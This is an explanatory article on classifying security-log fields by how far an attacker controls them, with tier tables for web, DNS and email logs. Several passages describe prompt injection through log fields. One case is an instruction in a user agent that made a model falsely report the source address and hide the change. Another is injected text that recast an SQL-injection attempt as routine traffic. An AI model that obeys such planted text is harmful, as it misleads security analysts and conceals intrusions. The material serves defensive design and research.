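# Classifying log fields by how far an attacker can control them

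## Who writes the contents of a security log

Classifying log fields by attacker control is a computer security method that sorts the parts of a log record by how far an outsider can determine their contents. Computers, network devices and cloud services keep logs of events such as page requests, logins and programs starting. Each event produces one record made up of fields, which are named slots for single values such as a time, an address or a user name. Defenders search these records for signs of a break-in. Some of the values come from the defenders' own machines, and others come word for word from the person breaking in. The same record usually contains both, with nothing to mark which is which.

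### From sensor to analyst

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions. Its analysts decide which alarms deserve attention (triage), investigate those, and contain the damage, for instance by disconnecting a machine or disabling an account. They work from telemetry, the records that sensors, servers and cloud services send them.

A record goes through several stages before an analyst sees it. A sensor, such as a web server, a mail gateway or a program that monitors a laptop, produces the record. A collector picks it up, usually adds the time of arrival, and forwards it. Software then normalises records from many sources by rewriting them into one schema, an agreed list of field names with a type and a meaning for each. Without a shared schema, a visitor's address might appear as `src` in one product's records and `client_ip` in another's,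 and an analyst would have to search for both. At this stage, software may also add information from other sources, such as the location of an IP address. Agbabian (2024), introducing one widely used schema, calls this enrichment.

The finished record goes into a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store where analysts also write detection rules. A rule is a condition on field values, such as twenty failed logins for one account within a minute, and the SIEM raises an alert whenever records meet the condition.

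Language models read the logs at the end of this path. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes a common design: software fetches a batch of logs or alerts, places them in the model's input, and asks the model to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. Newer systems leave more of the work to the model. *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, an AWS post from March 2026, describes an agent that coordinates several others, which retrieve the team's written procedures, look up business context and analyse the logs. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the 2026 security conference DEF CON 34, Seymour says that security teams are adding such agents at every stage from triage to autonomous response, and that attackers write a large part of what the agents read. The size of that part depends on the source of the logs, and it is among the largest for web servers.

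### One record and its authors

The line below is invented. It follows the Combined Log Format, a common layout for the access logs of the Apache web server.

```
203.0.113.24 - mlopez [14/Sep/2026:09:12:44 +0000] "GET /reports/q3.pdf HTTP/1.1" 401 381 "https://www.example.com/start" "Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64)"
```

Suppose that the collector picks this line up two seconds later and attaches its own arrival time, 09:12:46.

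| Value | What it is | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.24 | Address the connection came from | The network |
| - | Result of an identity lookup on the visitor's machine (here, none) | The visitor's machine, if the server asks |
| mlopez | User name offered at login | The visitor |
| 14/Sep/2026:09:12:44 | Time the server received the request | The server |
| GET /reports/q3.pdf HTTP/1.1 | The request itself | The visitor |
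| 401 | Status code: login required | The server |
| 381 | Size of the reply in bytes | The server |
| https://www.example.com/start | Referer: the page that supposedly led here | The visitor |
| Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) | User agent: the visitor's software | The visitor |
| 09:12:46 | Time of arrival | The collector |

The visitor supplied four of the ten values and well over half of the characters in the line. Apache's *Log Files*, the manual for this format, defines the referer as the site the client "reports having been referred from" and the user agent as what the browser "reports about itself". A visitor can put other text in either field, and the server will log it.

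The user name is harder to classify because whether an attacker could have chosen it depends on the status code, which appears three fields later. Apache advises distrusting the name when the status code is 401, because the visitor has not yet logged in and could have typed anything. If the same request had succeeded on a password-protected page, the server would have checked the name.

A visitor cannot write arbitrary text into the address field but can choose where to connect from, and if a proxy sits between the visitor and the server, the log shows the proxy's address. A visitor can also influence the status code, since requesting a missing page produces a 404. The hyphen stands in for the result of an identity lookup, which Apache calls highly unreliable and which the server does not attempt unless an administrator switches it on.

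### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in data that a language model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and attributes the problem to how developers build applications. They combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then rely on the answer as if the model kept the two firmly separate. Current models do not enforce that separation. If a program asks a model to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction about what the summary should conclude, the model may follow it.

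The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types something into a web form and a database executes it as a command. Both attacks work because a system treats data as instructions. A program can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Language models have no equivalent, since they receive everything as one sequence of text. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports David C's conclusion that developers may never fully mitigate the weakness and that defenders should limit what a successful injection can do.

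Logs are an unusual setting for this attack. Elsewhere, an attacker has to plant text where a victim's software will later fetch it, such as on a web page or in a shared document. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who can only send traffic to a public server, with no password, no access to the internal network and no way to alter the logging system. That is enough, because the server logs the traffic by design. The attacker needs to know only that a model reads the logs at some point, not how the SOC has worded its prompt.

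The text an attacker puts in a log is also evidence of the attack. Someone probing a site for a database flaw puts the probe in the requested address, and an analyst has to see that address to recognise the attack. The same request, or even the same field, can also contain a sentence aimed at the model. A mail filter can discard a suspicious message with little loss, but a SOC that discards the suspicious part of a log loses the evidence of the intrusion.

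Pandey and Bhujang treat six fields as attacker-controlled: the user agent, the requested address, the payload, the DNS query, the attempted user name and the raw message. They placed injected text in these fields and tested one model, GPT-4o-mini; only some kinds of text misled it. Their list has no category for fields that an attacker can only partly control, such as a source address or a machine's hostname.

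### Log injection, the older problem

Engineers had reason to distrust individual log fields long before anyone gave logs to a language model. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that build log messages from outside input without neutralising special characters. The entry dates from 2006 and was originally named "Log Forging".

MITRE's example is a web application that expects a number and logs any input that isn't one. An ordinary mistake produces one line in the log, but an attacker who submits encoded line breaks followed by text formatted like a log entry can add another line, which falsely reports that a user logged out. Any program that treats each line as a separate event will accept the false line as real. Attackers can use such lines to cover their tracks, skew statistics or implicate somebody else. MITRE also mentions cruder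 aims, such as corrupting the file so that automatic processing fails, or exploiting a flaw in the program that processes it.

A line break is a control character, which directs a device instead of standing for a letter. Other control characters move a terminal's cursor or erase text already on the screen. Early versions of Apache wrote control characters to the log unfiltered. Red Hat's *CVE-2001-1556* describes how a remote attacker could use them to hide requests and fake source addresses when an administrator viewed the log with ordinary Unix tools. The server logged the true address, but control characters in another field made the terminal display a different one.

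Apache's developers responded with escaping, which replaces the dangerous character with a visible code. A commit message in the Apache source repository gives the purpose as "a clear distinction between client-supplied strings" and the server's own, and attributes the change to version 1.3.25. Erik C's bug report, *literal \t (x09) in mod_log_config*, quotes a passage of the manual which says that, from version 2.0.46, the escaping applied to the request line and to the request and response headers. So the server already treated some fields of a record differently because of who might have filled them.

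That kind of protection covers only the fields it is applied to. Covener (2025) announced in *CVE-2024-47252* that in Apache 2.4 releases up to 2.4.63, an untrusted client could again insert escape characters into log files. This was the same flaw, more than twenty years later, in fields that the escaping had missed. It affected configurations that logged certain variables from mod_ssl, the server's encryption module. Those variables reach the log through different format codes from the ones in the older manual passage. Apache rated the severity as low.

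Escaping works against forged lines and attacks on terminals because parsers and terminals react only to particular characters. A language model reacts to ordinary words, so an attacker can influence it with a plain English sentence in the user agent field, which contains nothing to escape.

### What common schemas record about a field

A schema would be the natural place to note who controls a field's value, because it defines each field once for every product that uses the schema. Two schemas dominate the public documentation. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a vendor-neutral Linux Foundation project that released version 1.8.0 in March 2026. The Elastic Common Schema (ECS) comes from the search company Elastic and its users.

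ECS gives each field a name, data type, description, example usage and level, which Elastic uses to indicate how strongly to expect the field to be present. The sample definitions in *Fields supported in schemas/*.yml*, a guide for ECS contributors, have the same parts plus a short description. According to Agbabian, OCSF gives each attribute (its word for a field) a name, type and description, and each event class marks the attribute as required, recommended or optional. OSSEM, a community collection of log dictionaries, gives each field only a name, type, description and sample value.

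A field's type helps determine its text capacity, meaning how much readable text of an attacker's choosing it can hold. A field that accepts only IP addresses can't hold a sentence, and OCSF uses numbered options instead of free text where it can. But the type doesn't show who wrote the value. For example, the user agent that a stranger sent and the name of the product that reported the event are both strings.

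lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, an unofficial rendering of the development version 1.9.0, lists hundreds of attributes. None of them records who controls a value, though a few have names that suggest it. `is_trusted` means that the event occurred on a trusted device, but trusted devices also log text supplied by attackers. `provider` holds the origin of the information associated with an event, and `reporter` holds the entity that first reported it. In version 1.7.0, which Tenzir documents, an event's metadata can also include the chain of logging systems that handled it and the transformations that software applied on the way. This provenance covers the event as a whole, so in the web-server record above it would be the same for the user agent and the status code.

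Field descriptions occasionally indicate who supplies the value. OCSF defines `comment` as a user-provided comment, and `sni` (the server name requested at the start of an encrypted connection) as something the client sends. An engineer reading the documentation can act on such hints, but a detection rule can't, because no field records who supplied the value.

ECS does record how far to believe a value, but only for `agent.id`, the identity that a collecting agent claims for itself. Elastic's *Event fields* includes `event.agent_id_status`, which the receiving system sets to `verified` or `mismatch` if it can check the claim, for example against the certificate with which the agent connected. Two other values cover missing information. A verified agent still forwards a hostile user-agent string exactly as it arrived. The field `event.hash` holds a hash of the raw record, which can help to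 show that nobody altered the text after the hash was made, but not who wrote it.

AWS argues in its post that the consistent definitions and unambiguous types of OCSF attributes keep a model from misinterpreting the data. The definitions do tell a model what a field means, for example that `user_agent` identifies a browser and an operating system, but they don't indicate that a stranger wrote the string.

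Defenders who want that information have to add it themselves, and one way is to assign each field a trust tier based on how closely an attacker could make its value match one they wanted. An attacker could choose every character of the user agent in the September record, but could do little to control the collector's arrival time beyond choosing when to send the request.

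## Defining the tiers and the tests for placing a field

Many fields fall between the user agent and the collector's arrival time. Three tiers give them a place of their own:

- An attacker-written field stores text exactly, or almost exactly, as an outside party supplied it. The only limits are on its length and perhaps on a few characters that the logging software escapes. The user agent is an example.
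- An attacker-influenced field holds a value that an attacker can choose only within limits that a protocol or system sets, or can change by acting differently. Source addresses and hostnames belong here.
- A system-generated field holds a value that the defender's own sensor or service produces, such as the collector's arrival time.

A field that fits two definitions goes into the less trusted tier. The status code, which the web server produces but a visitor can influence, is therefore attacker-influenced. The definitions ignore effects that come only from when, or how often, an attacker acts. An attacker who waits an hour gets a later arrival time, and if that counted as influence, no field describing the attacker's activity would be system-generated.

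A tier describes what an attacker could do with a field, regardless of what happened in a particular record. The user agent field is attacker-written even though nearly all user agents come from ordinary browsers, because nothing in the record distinguishes a browser's own string from an invented one.

### Tests for placing a field

Classification starts with who chose a field's bytes, because even a reliable sensor records what strangers send. In the journal, the log kept by the Linux service manager systemd, field names partly show this. Programs supply some fields of each entry, and the journal adds others under names that begin with an underscore. The manual calls the underscored fields trusted, because client programs cannot alter them. For example, `_PID` holds the process number that the journal obtained, while `SYSLOG_PID` holds the one that the program gave for itself, which the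 journal accepts without even checking that it is a number.

`_CMDLINE` is also on the trusted list. It holds the command line (program name and arguments) of the process behind the entry. The journal looks this value up itself, but whoever starts a process chooses its arguments, so the field is attacker-written if the attacker can run a program on the machine.

The next test is what limits the attacker's choice of value. The names in a DNS query log are attacker-written, because DNS itself restricts only the length of labels (the parts between the dots). Elz and Bush (1997) explain in *Clarifications to the DNS Specification* that any binary string can serve as a label. Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain names*, the specification of the internet's naming system, recommends labels made of letters, digits and hyphens, but this is not a rule, so it doesn't put query names in the middle tier. Hostnames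 are more limited, because the systems that use them impose their own rules. For instance, Microsoft's *choose NetBIOS name of Windows 11 computer* lists nine characters that a Windows machine's short network name cannot contain.

Sometimes the strictest limit on what an attacker can put in a field is that the value has to work. An attacker can put any source address on a single packet, but can't complete a web request without receiving the server's replies. The address in an access log must therefore be one where the attacker can receive those replies, directly or through a relay. The name in a DNS query, by contrast, doesn't have to exist, because a server can log the query either way.

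Choosing a field's value may also require access. An attacker needs no access to set a user agent, but needs a valid account to choose a process's arguments, administrator rights to rename a machine, and control of the collector to falsify the arrival time it records. Someone who connects a personal laptop to a network already has administrator rights on it and can give it any name, so setting a hostname that a client reports about itself requires less access than it seems to.

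Finally, software may change the value on its way to the log by shortening it, changing its capitalization or encoding it. *AUDIT* (Woodhouse, 2005), a change to the Linux kernel's audit log, dealt with forged entries hidden in strings such as file names. Its new function wrote a string in hexadecimal if it contained anything but basic printable characters. That protects the log's structure, but the tools that read the audit log can turn the hexadecimal back into text. The tests therefore apply to the value in the form that an analyst, a rule or a model receives.

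### Carrying instructions and being false

A single scale of trust does not distinguish between two ways a field can harm a defender. The field can carry instructions to a language model if it has room for readable text. It can also be false, or true but misleading, even if it contains no text.

A source port is the number that identifies the sender's end of a connection. It cannot carry free text, but the sender can usually choose it. DNS servers answer from port 53, so a rule that treats all traffic from source port 53 as DNS replies will also let through an attacker's traffic sent from that port. An attacker can also get around rules based on a file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Even when the sensor records the hash correctly, a rule that blocks a known malicious file by its hash fails once the attacker changes one byte of the file, and a rule that permits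 approved files by their hashes lets an intruder run an approved administration tool.

The user agent field, by contrast, accurately records what the client sent but can contain a sentence aimed at a model.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that restricts the types of data one model can pass to another. The first model reads the untrusted text but cannot choose actions. The second model chooses the actions, and receives from the first only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. In a shopping task, the first model scored each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The second model used the median scores and did not see the reviews.

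Without the defence, injected instructions succeeded in 31.7% of cases in the shopping task, 63% in a calendar task and 98.9% in a bug-fixing task. With it, none succeeded. The agents shopped and scheduled as well as before, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to repairs depending heavily on the wording of the bug report. They do not try to defend against misleading data, and they acknowledge that an attacker could still cause the first model to pass on irrelevant information. A reviewer can therefore still try to lower a product's score, even without being able to give the shopping agent instructions.

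False data can do serious damage even when it contains no instructions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that picks software libraries by their reported success rates. An attacker sends it false reports in which a secure library fails and a malicious one succeeds, and the agent begins recommending the malicious library. Checking whether a single source sent most of the failure reports would work better than searching the reports for commands, because they contain none.

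The Linux audit system separates text from numbers in a similar way. Red Hat's *Guide to writing well formed audit events* says programmers should take special precautions with a value if ordinary programs can influence it and it is not numeric. A number needs no encoding, whoever chose it, because digits cannot disrupt parsing of the log, though the number can still be wrong. A file name with spaces is logged as hexadecimal because spaces separate fields, but a file name made of English words joined by hyphens is logged as readable text.

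### Text capacity in numbers

An engineer can work out a field's text capacity from its format and any truncation along the way. Capacity is commonly measured in English words, at about six characters each, including the following space or hyphen.

Mockapetris limits a DNS label to 63 bytes and a whole name to 255. The longest name that a person can read is slightly shorter, as Microsoft's *What is the real maximum length of a DNS name?* explains. In transmission, each label follows a byte that gives its length, and a zero byte ends the name. Most of the length bytes take the place of dots, but the first one and the final zero do not, which leaves 255 − 2 = 253 characters. Three labels of 63 characters, a fourth of 61 and three dots fill this exactly:

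63 + 1 + 63 + 1 + 63 + 1 + 61 = 253

An attacker who wants the query to reach their own server has to end the name with a domain they control. An ending such as `.example.com` would take up 12 characters and leave 241, enough for about forty words.

NetBIOS names, an older kind of name for Windows machines, are much shorter. They occupy 16 bytes. The user chooses the first 15, and Microsoft reserves the last for a code that indicates what the name refers to. A user agent has no fixed maximum length. In a message to the HTTP working group, Nottingham (2025) explained that software and its operators set their own arbitrary limits on header length. The last row of the table assumes a server that accepts 8,000 characters.

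| Field | Longest value | Capacity in bits | Readable text an attacker can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source port | 5 digits | 16 | None |
| NetBIOS name | 15 characters | about 78 | 2 or 3 words |
| SHA-256 file hash | 64 hexadecimal digits | 256 | None |
| DNS label | 63 characters | about 328 | about 10 words |
| Whole DNS name | 253 characters | about 1,300 | about 40 words |
| User agent | 8,000 characters (assumed) | about 52,600 | about 1,300 words |

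The third column gives the number of bits needed to tell all possible values apart. For *n* characters from an alphabet of *k* symbols, this is *n* × log₂ *k*. In the rows for names, *k* is 37 (26 letters without regard to case, ten digits and the hyphen), so a NetBIOS name has 15 × 5.21, or about 78 bits. In the user agent row, *k* is 95, the number of printable ASCII characters.

An attacker has less control over a SHA-256 hash than over a NetBIOS name, even though the hash holds more than three times as much by this measure. The person who names a machine can pick all 15 characters. The hash function determines all 64 digits of a file's hash, so the person who supplies the file can get a particular prefix only by changing the file and trying again. A hash that starts with four chosen digits, such as "dead", takes about 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average, and each further digit multiplies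 that number by 16. Ten digits take more than a trillion attempts, and the only letters available are a to f.

Unlike with a hash, an attacker can choose every bit of a port number, but the number still contains no text. The 16 bits that encode 18505 also encode the letters "HI", so forty connections from chosen ports could spell out eighty characters, but only for a reader who knew to decode them. Capacity in bits matters if a program, or a model with a reason to try, might do the decoding. Jacob and colleagues guard against this by limiting the length of the lists of values that pass between their two models.

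A few words can be enough for an injection. One of the examples that Pandey and Bhujang print is eight words long and would fit in a single DNS label if the words were joined with hyphens. It is the type of injection that most often misled their model when it classified logs. A NetBIOS name is limited to 15 characters, which leaves room for little more than a word such as "approved".

The smallest length limit between the attacker and the reader determines how much text a field can deliver. If the SIEM cuts every string at 100 characters, a DNS name can deliver 16 words instead of 40. But an attacker can spread a message over several fields or records, so a limit on each field does not limit the total attacker text in a prompt.

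### Two tiers, three tiers or a table

Many designs use two tiers. In information-flow control, a technique that attaches security labels to data and follows them through a program, the standard integrity labels are trusted and untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual rule that data derived from both counts as untrusted. Two labels are easy to assign and audit, and they suit fields at either extreme of attacker control. File names need encoding because users can influence them, but a contributor to the Linux audit mailing-list thread *What is the bug* argues that the field `op`, which names the operation performed, never does, since trusted audit code always fills it in.

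Source addresses and hostnames do not fit a scheme with only two labels, trusted and untrusted. If they are labeled trusted, a rule may disable the wrong machine because an attacker used its name. If they are labeled untrusted, they fall under the same restrictions as free text, even though analysts need them in almost every investigation and a source address cannot contain a sentence. A team with only these two labels will probably start making exceptions, which become an undefined third tier, so it is better to define that tier at the outset.

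The middle tier, attacker-influenced, includes fields that can hold different amounts of text. Source ports hold none, while hostnames hold two words on some systems and ten on others. Whether a model may safely read a field depends on how much text the field can hold, so knowing that it is in this tier isn't enough to decide.

A small table of properties for each field solves this. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting The Pyramid*, a method for judging how easily an attacker can evade a detection rule, also uses more than one dimension. Its rows rank what a rule observes, from values an attacker can trivially change at the bottom to behaviour that an attack technique requires at the top. Its columns show where the data came from, such as an application or the operating system's kernel. The ranking measures how easily an attacker can evade a rule, while the tiers measure how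 far an attacker can choose what a field contains. For example, an attacker can evade a rule that matches a file's hash by changing the hash with almost no effort, but can hardly use the hash to write a message because they cannot decide what the new one will be.

The drawback of a table is that a schema with hundreds of fields needs several answers for each one, and some of the answers require testing. In *Causality Laundering* (2026), which tracks the trust level of data passing between an agent's tools, a field inherits the level of the whole tool result if no engineer has done this work and set a separate level for it. Tracking by field then gains nothing over tracking by record. In a log, the user agent would get the same level as the status code beside it.

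A team can use both. The table holds the evidence, and the tier is a short label derived from it that rules and analysts can use without reading every column. Teams with little time should begin with the text fields that their rules or models already read.

### The attacker behind a tier

A field's tier depends on what the attacker can already do. Pandey and Bhujang assume an outsider with no password. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026), which sorts the fields of cloud records into provider-derived and client-supplied, assumes an intruder who already has working credentials. Such an intruder can choose the names of stored objects that an outsider may be unable to touch. Two teams could correctly classify the same schema and get different results because they assumed different attackers.

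A field's tier can only fall as an attacker gains more access. An outsider cannot control the command line of a process on a well-protected server, but somebody with an account there can write it. systemd lets programs with full privileges name another process in a journal entry, and the journal then adds that process's details. An intruder with those privileges could attach accurate details of a harmless program to a misleading message. They could also replace the logging software, and then no value produced on that machine would be dependable. Only values added elsewhere, such as the collector's arrival time, would keep their tier.

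Every classification should name the attacker it assumes. If the table also records the least access an attacker needs to choose each field's value, the team can reassign the tiers for a different attacker without starting over. For example, if analysts learn during an incident that an intruder has administrator rights on a server, they can lower the tier of every field that server produced.

### Why unknown fields start as attacker-written

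New software versions add fields, and no team classifies all of them on the first day. A field should count as attacker-written until someone has applied the tests to it. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026), which checks an agent's actions before they take effect, works the same way. A policy lists the trusted sources, and the monitor treats everything else as untrusted.

If a harmless field starts in the lowest tier, somebody complains when a rule fails to act or a model lacks a value it needed. Nobody is likely to notice an attacker-written field that starts in the highest tier until an attacker uses it, because everything appears to work. This argument applies only to trust in a value. For secrecy, *Kairos* treats unlisted data as public, so the monitor would release any sensitive data it failed to recognise.

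*APPA* (2026), another design for controlling what agents do with data, gives results from unlabelled tools a separate "unknown" mark instead of a default level. The mark ranks neither above nor below the trusted and suspicious levels. It distinguishes fields that still need a review from those already found to contain text written by strangers. But a program that assembles a prompt has to either include the field or leave it out, so a log classification can record the field as unclassified and have all software treat it as attacker-written until someone reviews it.

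### A classification entry

The user name in the September record needs an entry with a condition because the answers depend on the status code. The entry below assumes the attacker is an outsider who may have stolen one user's password.

| User name, Apache access log | Server refused the login (status 401) | Server accepted the login |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the value | The visitor | Whoever named the account |
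| What limits it | The length the server accepts | It must match an existing account |
| Least access needed | None | The account's password |
| Changes on the way | Not tested, so assume none | Not tested, so assume none |
| Text capacity | Up to the server's limit | The length of the account name |
| Can it carry instructions? | Yes | Only if an attacker named the account |
| What could be false | All of it, since nobody checked it | Who was using the password |
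| Tier | Attacker-written | Attacker-influenced |

The right-hand column applies only where the organisation creates the accounts. On a site where anyone can register, an attacker can register a name containing a message, log in with it, and have the server confirm it as genuine. The field is then attacker-written in both cases, and its text capacity is the length of the longest name the registration form accepts.

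A rule can pick the correct column only if it has access to the status code. If normalisation copies the user name into a shared field but not the status code, the left-hand column applies to every record.

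## Classifying web, DNS and email fields

Anyone on the internet can make a web server, DNS resolver or mail gateway write a log record with a single request, lookup or message. The classifications below assume an outsider who has no password for the defender's systems but can rent servers, register domains and send email.

### Web and firewall logs

| Field | Writer | Limits | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
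| Path | Visitor | Server's length limit | Attacker-written | The page need not exist |
| Query string | Visitor | Server's length limit | Attacker-written | Most sites ignore parameters they don't recognise |
| User agent | Visitor | Server's header limit | Attacker-written | Nothing checks it |
| Referrer | Visitor | Server's header limit | Attacker-written | The page it names need not exist |
| Server name requested | Visitor | Length of a DNS name | Attacker-written | Many servers answer whatever name a visitor requests |
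| Site that answered | Server | Names in the server's configuration | Attacker-influenced | The visitor picks the site |
| Status code | Server | Three digits | Attacker-influenced | The visitor can provoke many of the codes |
| Bytes sent | Server | A whole number | Attacker-influenced | The visitor picks what to download |
| Client address | Server, from the connection | The visitor must be able to receive replies there | Attacker-influenced | The visitor can connect through a relay |
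| Source address of a blocked packet | Sender | Any IP address | Attacker-influenced | The sender needs no reply |
| Firewall action | Firewall | Allow or block | Attacker-influenced | The sender picks traffic that matches a rule |
| Time received | Server or firewall | The machine's clock | System-generated | Nothing in the request enters it |

The query string is the part of a web address after the question mark. A visitor can add a sentence to the query string of an ordinary page and usually still get the page, with status 200. Showing a model only the log entries for successful requests therefore doesn't keep attacker-written text away from it. Showing it only the requests that a firewall blocked doesn't either, because the firewall logs their paths and headers too.

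A visitor can control quite closely how many bytes the server sends. On a search page that repeats the search term, each extra character in the term makes the reply about one byte longer.

The status code keeps its tier only if the parser extracts the right number from the log line. A 1999 message to the Bugtraq security mailing list showed a request that contained a quotation mark, a false status code and a false size. Apache logged the request unchanged, so a parser that took the quotation mark for the end of the request would read the false 404 instead of the server's 200. Later versions of Apache put a backslash before the quotation mark, which helps only if the parser recognizes the backslash as an escape.

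Turning on Apache's `HostnameLookups` setting moves the client address into the attacker-written tier. Apache then tries to find a hostname for the address and logs the name instead. Whoever controls the reverse DNS records for an address chooses that name, so an attacker who rents a server and can set its reverse name can put words joined by hyphens in a column that normally holds only IP addresses. Apache recommends leaving the setting off because the lookups slow the server down.

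### X-Forwarded-For

Many web servers sit behind a reverse proxy or load balancer, which receives each request first and passes it on, so the log shows the proxy's address. To preserve the visitor's address, the proxy puts it in a request header called X-Forwarded-For, but visitors can also send this header themselves.

AWS's *HTTP headers and Application Load Balancers* lists three ways its load balancer can treat an X-Forwarded-For header that is already present in a request. The table shows these treatments for a visitor at 203.0.113.24 who sends the header with the invented address 198.51.100.7. The last row shows a fourth treatment, which other proxies offer.

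| Treatment | Header the web server receives | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Append (AWS's default) | 198.51.100.7, 203.0.113.24 | Last entry attacker-influenced, the rest attacker-written |
| Preserve | 198.51.100.7 | Attacker-written |
| Remove | None | No value to classify |
| Overwrite | 203.0.113.24 | Attacker-influenced |

Entries supplied by the visitor belong in the lowest tier because the header is text, so a visitor can send words where the server expects an address. A proxy that only appends to the header doesn't have to check what is already there. http.dev's *X-Forwarded-For*, a reference page for web developers, recommends that the outermost proxy overwrite the header, which removes the visitor's text.

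Where the proxies append, software has to read the list from the right. Safir's *Handling X-Forwarded-* headers*, the documentation of a Python library, describes the procedure: start with the last entry, discard the addresses of known proxies, and take the first address left. If the request above passed through two proxies, and the outer one had the address 10.0.0.5, the server would receive this list:

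```
198.51.100.7, 203.0.113.24, 10.0.0.5
```

The software discards 10.0.0.5 and finds the visitor's real address. Software that reads from the left would take the invented one. A newer standard header, Forwarded, has the same weakness. *Forwarded HTTP Extension* (Petersson and Nilsson, 2014) warns that every machine on the way, including the visitor's, can change the header, and that even when a proxy is trusted, the addresses listed before the request reached it can't be.

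Reading from the right works only if every request comes through the proxy. A visitor who can reach the web server directly can write the whole list. *Module ngx_http_realip_module* describes an add-on for the nginx web server that replaces the client address with the one in the header when the request comes from an address the administrator has listed as trusted. If the trusted addresses include a cloud provider's entire range, an attacker can rent a machine in that range and choose the address that nginx logs.

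Other configurations put the raw X-Forwarded-For header where analysts expect an observed address. A comment in a sample file in Teradata's *Apache Log Configuration* suggests logging this header instead of the client address when the server is behind a reverse proxy. If the proxy appends to the existing header, following that advice puts attacker-written text in the first column of the access log.

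A software update can also change which entry comes last. Red Hat's *Source peer IP address is no longer printed in access log* describes an Apache server that, up to version 2.4.6, logged the header with the connecting machine's address added at the end. After an update to 2.4.37, it logged only what the client had sent. A rule that took the last entry would still run without an error, but the visitor would now choose the address.

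### Demonstrations with web headers

In September 2025 Tom Neaves, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, showed that text in the user agent field could make a model misstate a different field. In the test, described in LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, he sent a web request whose user agent ended with an instruction to replace the source address in any summary and not mention the change. A model with a short prompt to help security analysts and summarise logs then reported the false address. The same kind of instruction worked in the requested path, which a person can type into a browser's address bar.

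The log still held the true address, so no classification of the address field would have prevented the error. The model read the address and the user agent together, and text in the user agent changed what it reported about the address. The model also omitted the instruction when it repeated the user agent and path in its summaries, so an analyst reading only the summary would have seen an ordinary browser requesting an ordinary page.

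This is a proof of concept. Neaves withheld the model's name and didn't report the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Pandey and Bhujang did measure success rates, but they added the injected text to one randomly chosen field in each malicious log and did not break the results down by field, so their figures can't show whether a user agent is more dangerous than a path. They do describe one successful injection in the requested address. The text imitated the end of the log and then added a verdict that the traffic was harmless, which led the model to summarise an SQL injection attempt as routine traffic.

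Some software doesn't limit how much text it writes to a log. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that can read its own logs when a user asks it to fix a problem. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the program logged request headers whenever a certain kind of connection closed early, and that a sender without a login could get almost 14,800 characters, or about 2,500 words, into the log.

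The project's own advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), confirms that versions up to 2026.2.12 logged headers, including the user agent, without neutralising them or limiting their length. It does not give the figure of 14,800. It rates the severity as low, with limited impact if nobody feeds the logs to a language model or other automation. Version 2026.2.13 removes control and formatting characters and shortens the values. Only the shortening gives much protection against an instruction in plain English.

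Eye Security could not reliably make the assistant act on the injected text. In the test it describes, the assistant noticed the text and warned the user. The researchers still thought a determined attacker might do better with so much space. OpenClaw also joined the connection's address and four request header values into a single string, so the attacker writes the whole message.

### DNS logs

A DNS resolver looks up names for an organisation's machines and can log both the questions and the answers.

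| Field | Writer | Limits | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query name | Whoever causes the query | Length of a DNS name | Attacker-written | The name need not exist |
| Query type | Machine that asks | A fixed list | Attacker-influenced | An outsider can cause particular types of lookup |
| Client address | Resolver, from the query | Normally a machine on the defender's network | Attacker-influenced | An outsider can cause some machines to ask |
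| Response code | Domain's server or the resolver | A fixed list | Attacker-influenced | The domain's owner decides which names exist |
| Text in an answer | Domain's owner | 255 bytes per string, with several strings allowed | Attacker-written | The record type exists to hold free text |
| Name in an answer | Domain's owner | Length of a DNS name | Attacker-written | The owner can choose any words |
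| Address in an answer | Domain's owner | Any IP address | Attacker-influenced | The address may be somebody else's |
| Resolver's name | Resolver | Its configuration | System-generated | Nothing in the query or answer enters it |
| Time received | Resolver | Its clock | System-generated | Nothing in the query or answer enters it |

An outsider can supply the query name even though a resolver usually accepts queries only from its own organisation's machines, because those machines look up names that outsiders give them. A browser looks up the names in a web page, and a mail server looks up the domain that a message appears to come from.

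An attacker can put names of their choice into a DNS resolver's log by connecting to a mail server. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) describes a check that some mail servers run on each connection. The server looks up the connecting address in DNS to find its names, then looks up each name to check whether any resolves to that address. An attacker who controls the reverse records for the address chooses those names. They appear in the resolver's log first as answers and then as queries, with the defender's mail server as the client.

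Kucherawy requires a limit on the number of names looked up and mentions ten as an example. With a limit of ten and about forty words per name, one connection could put about 400 words into the query log. The client address is accurate in all these records, but an analyst would be wrong to treat it as evidence of an infected mail server.

The owner of a domain can point it at any IP address, including a bank's or one of the defender's own. If a team automatically blocks every address that a malicious domain resolves to, the domain's owner decides which addresses the team blocks.

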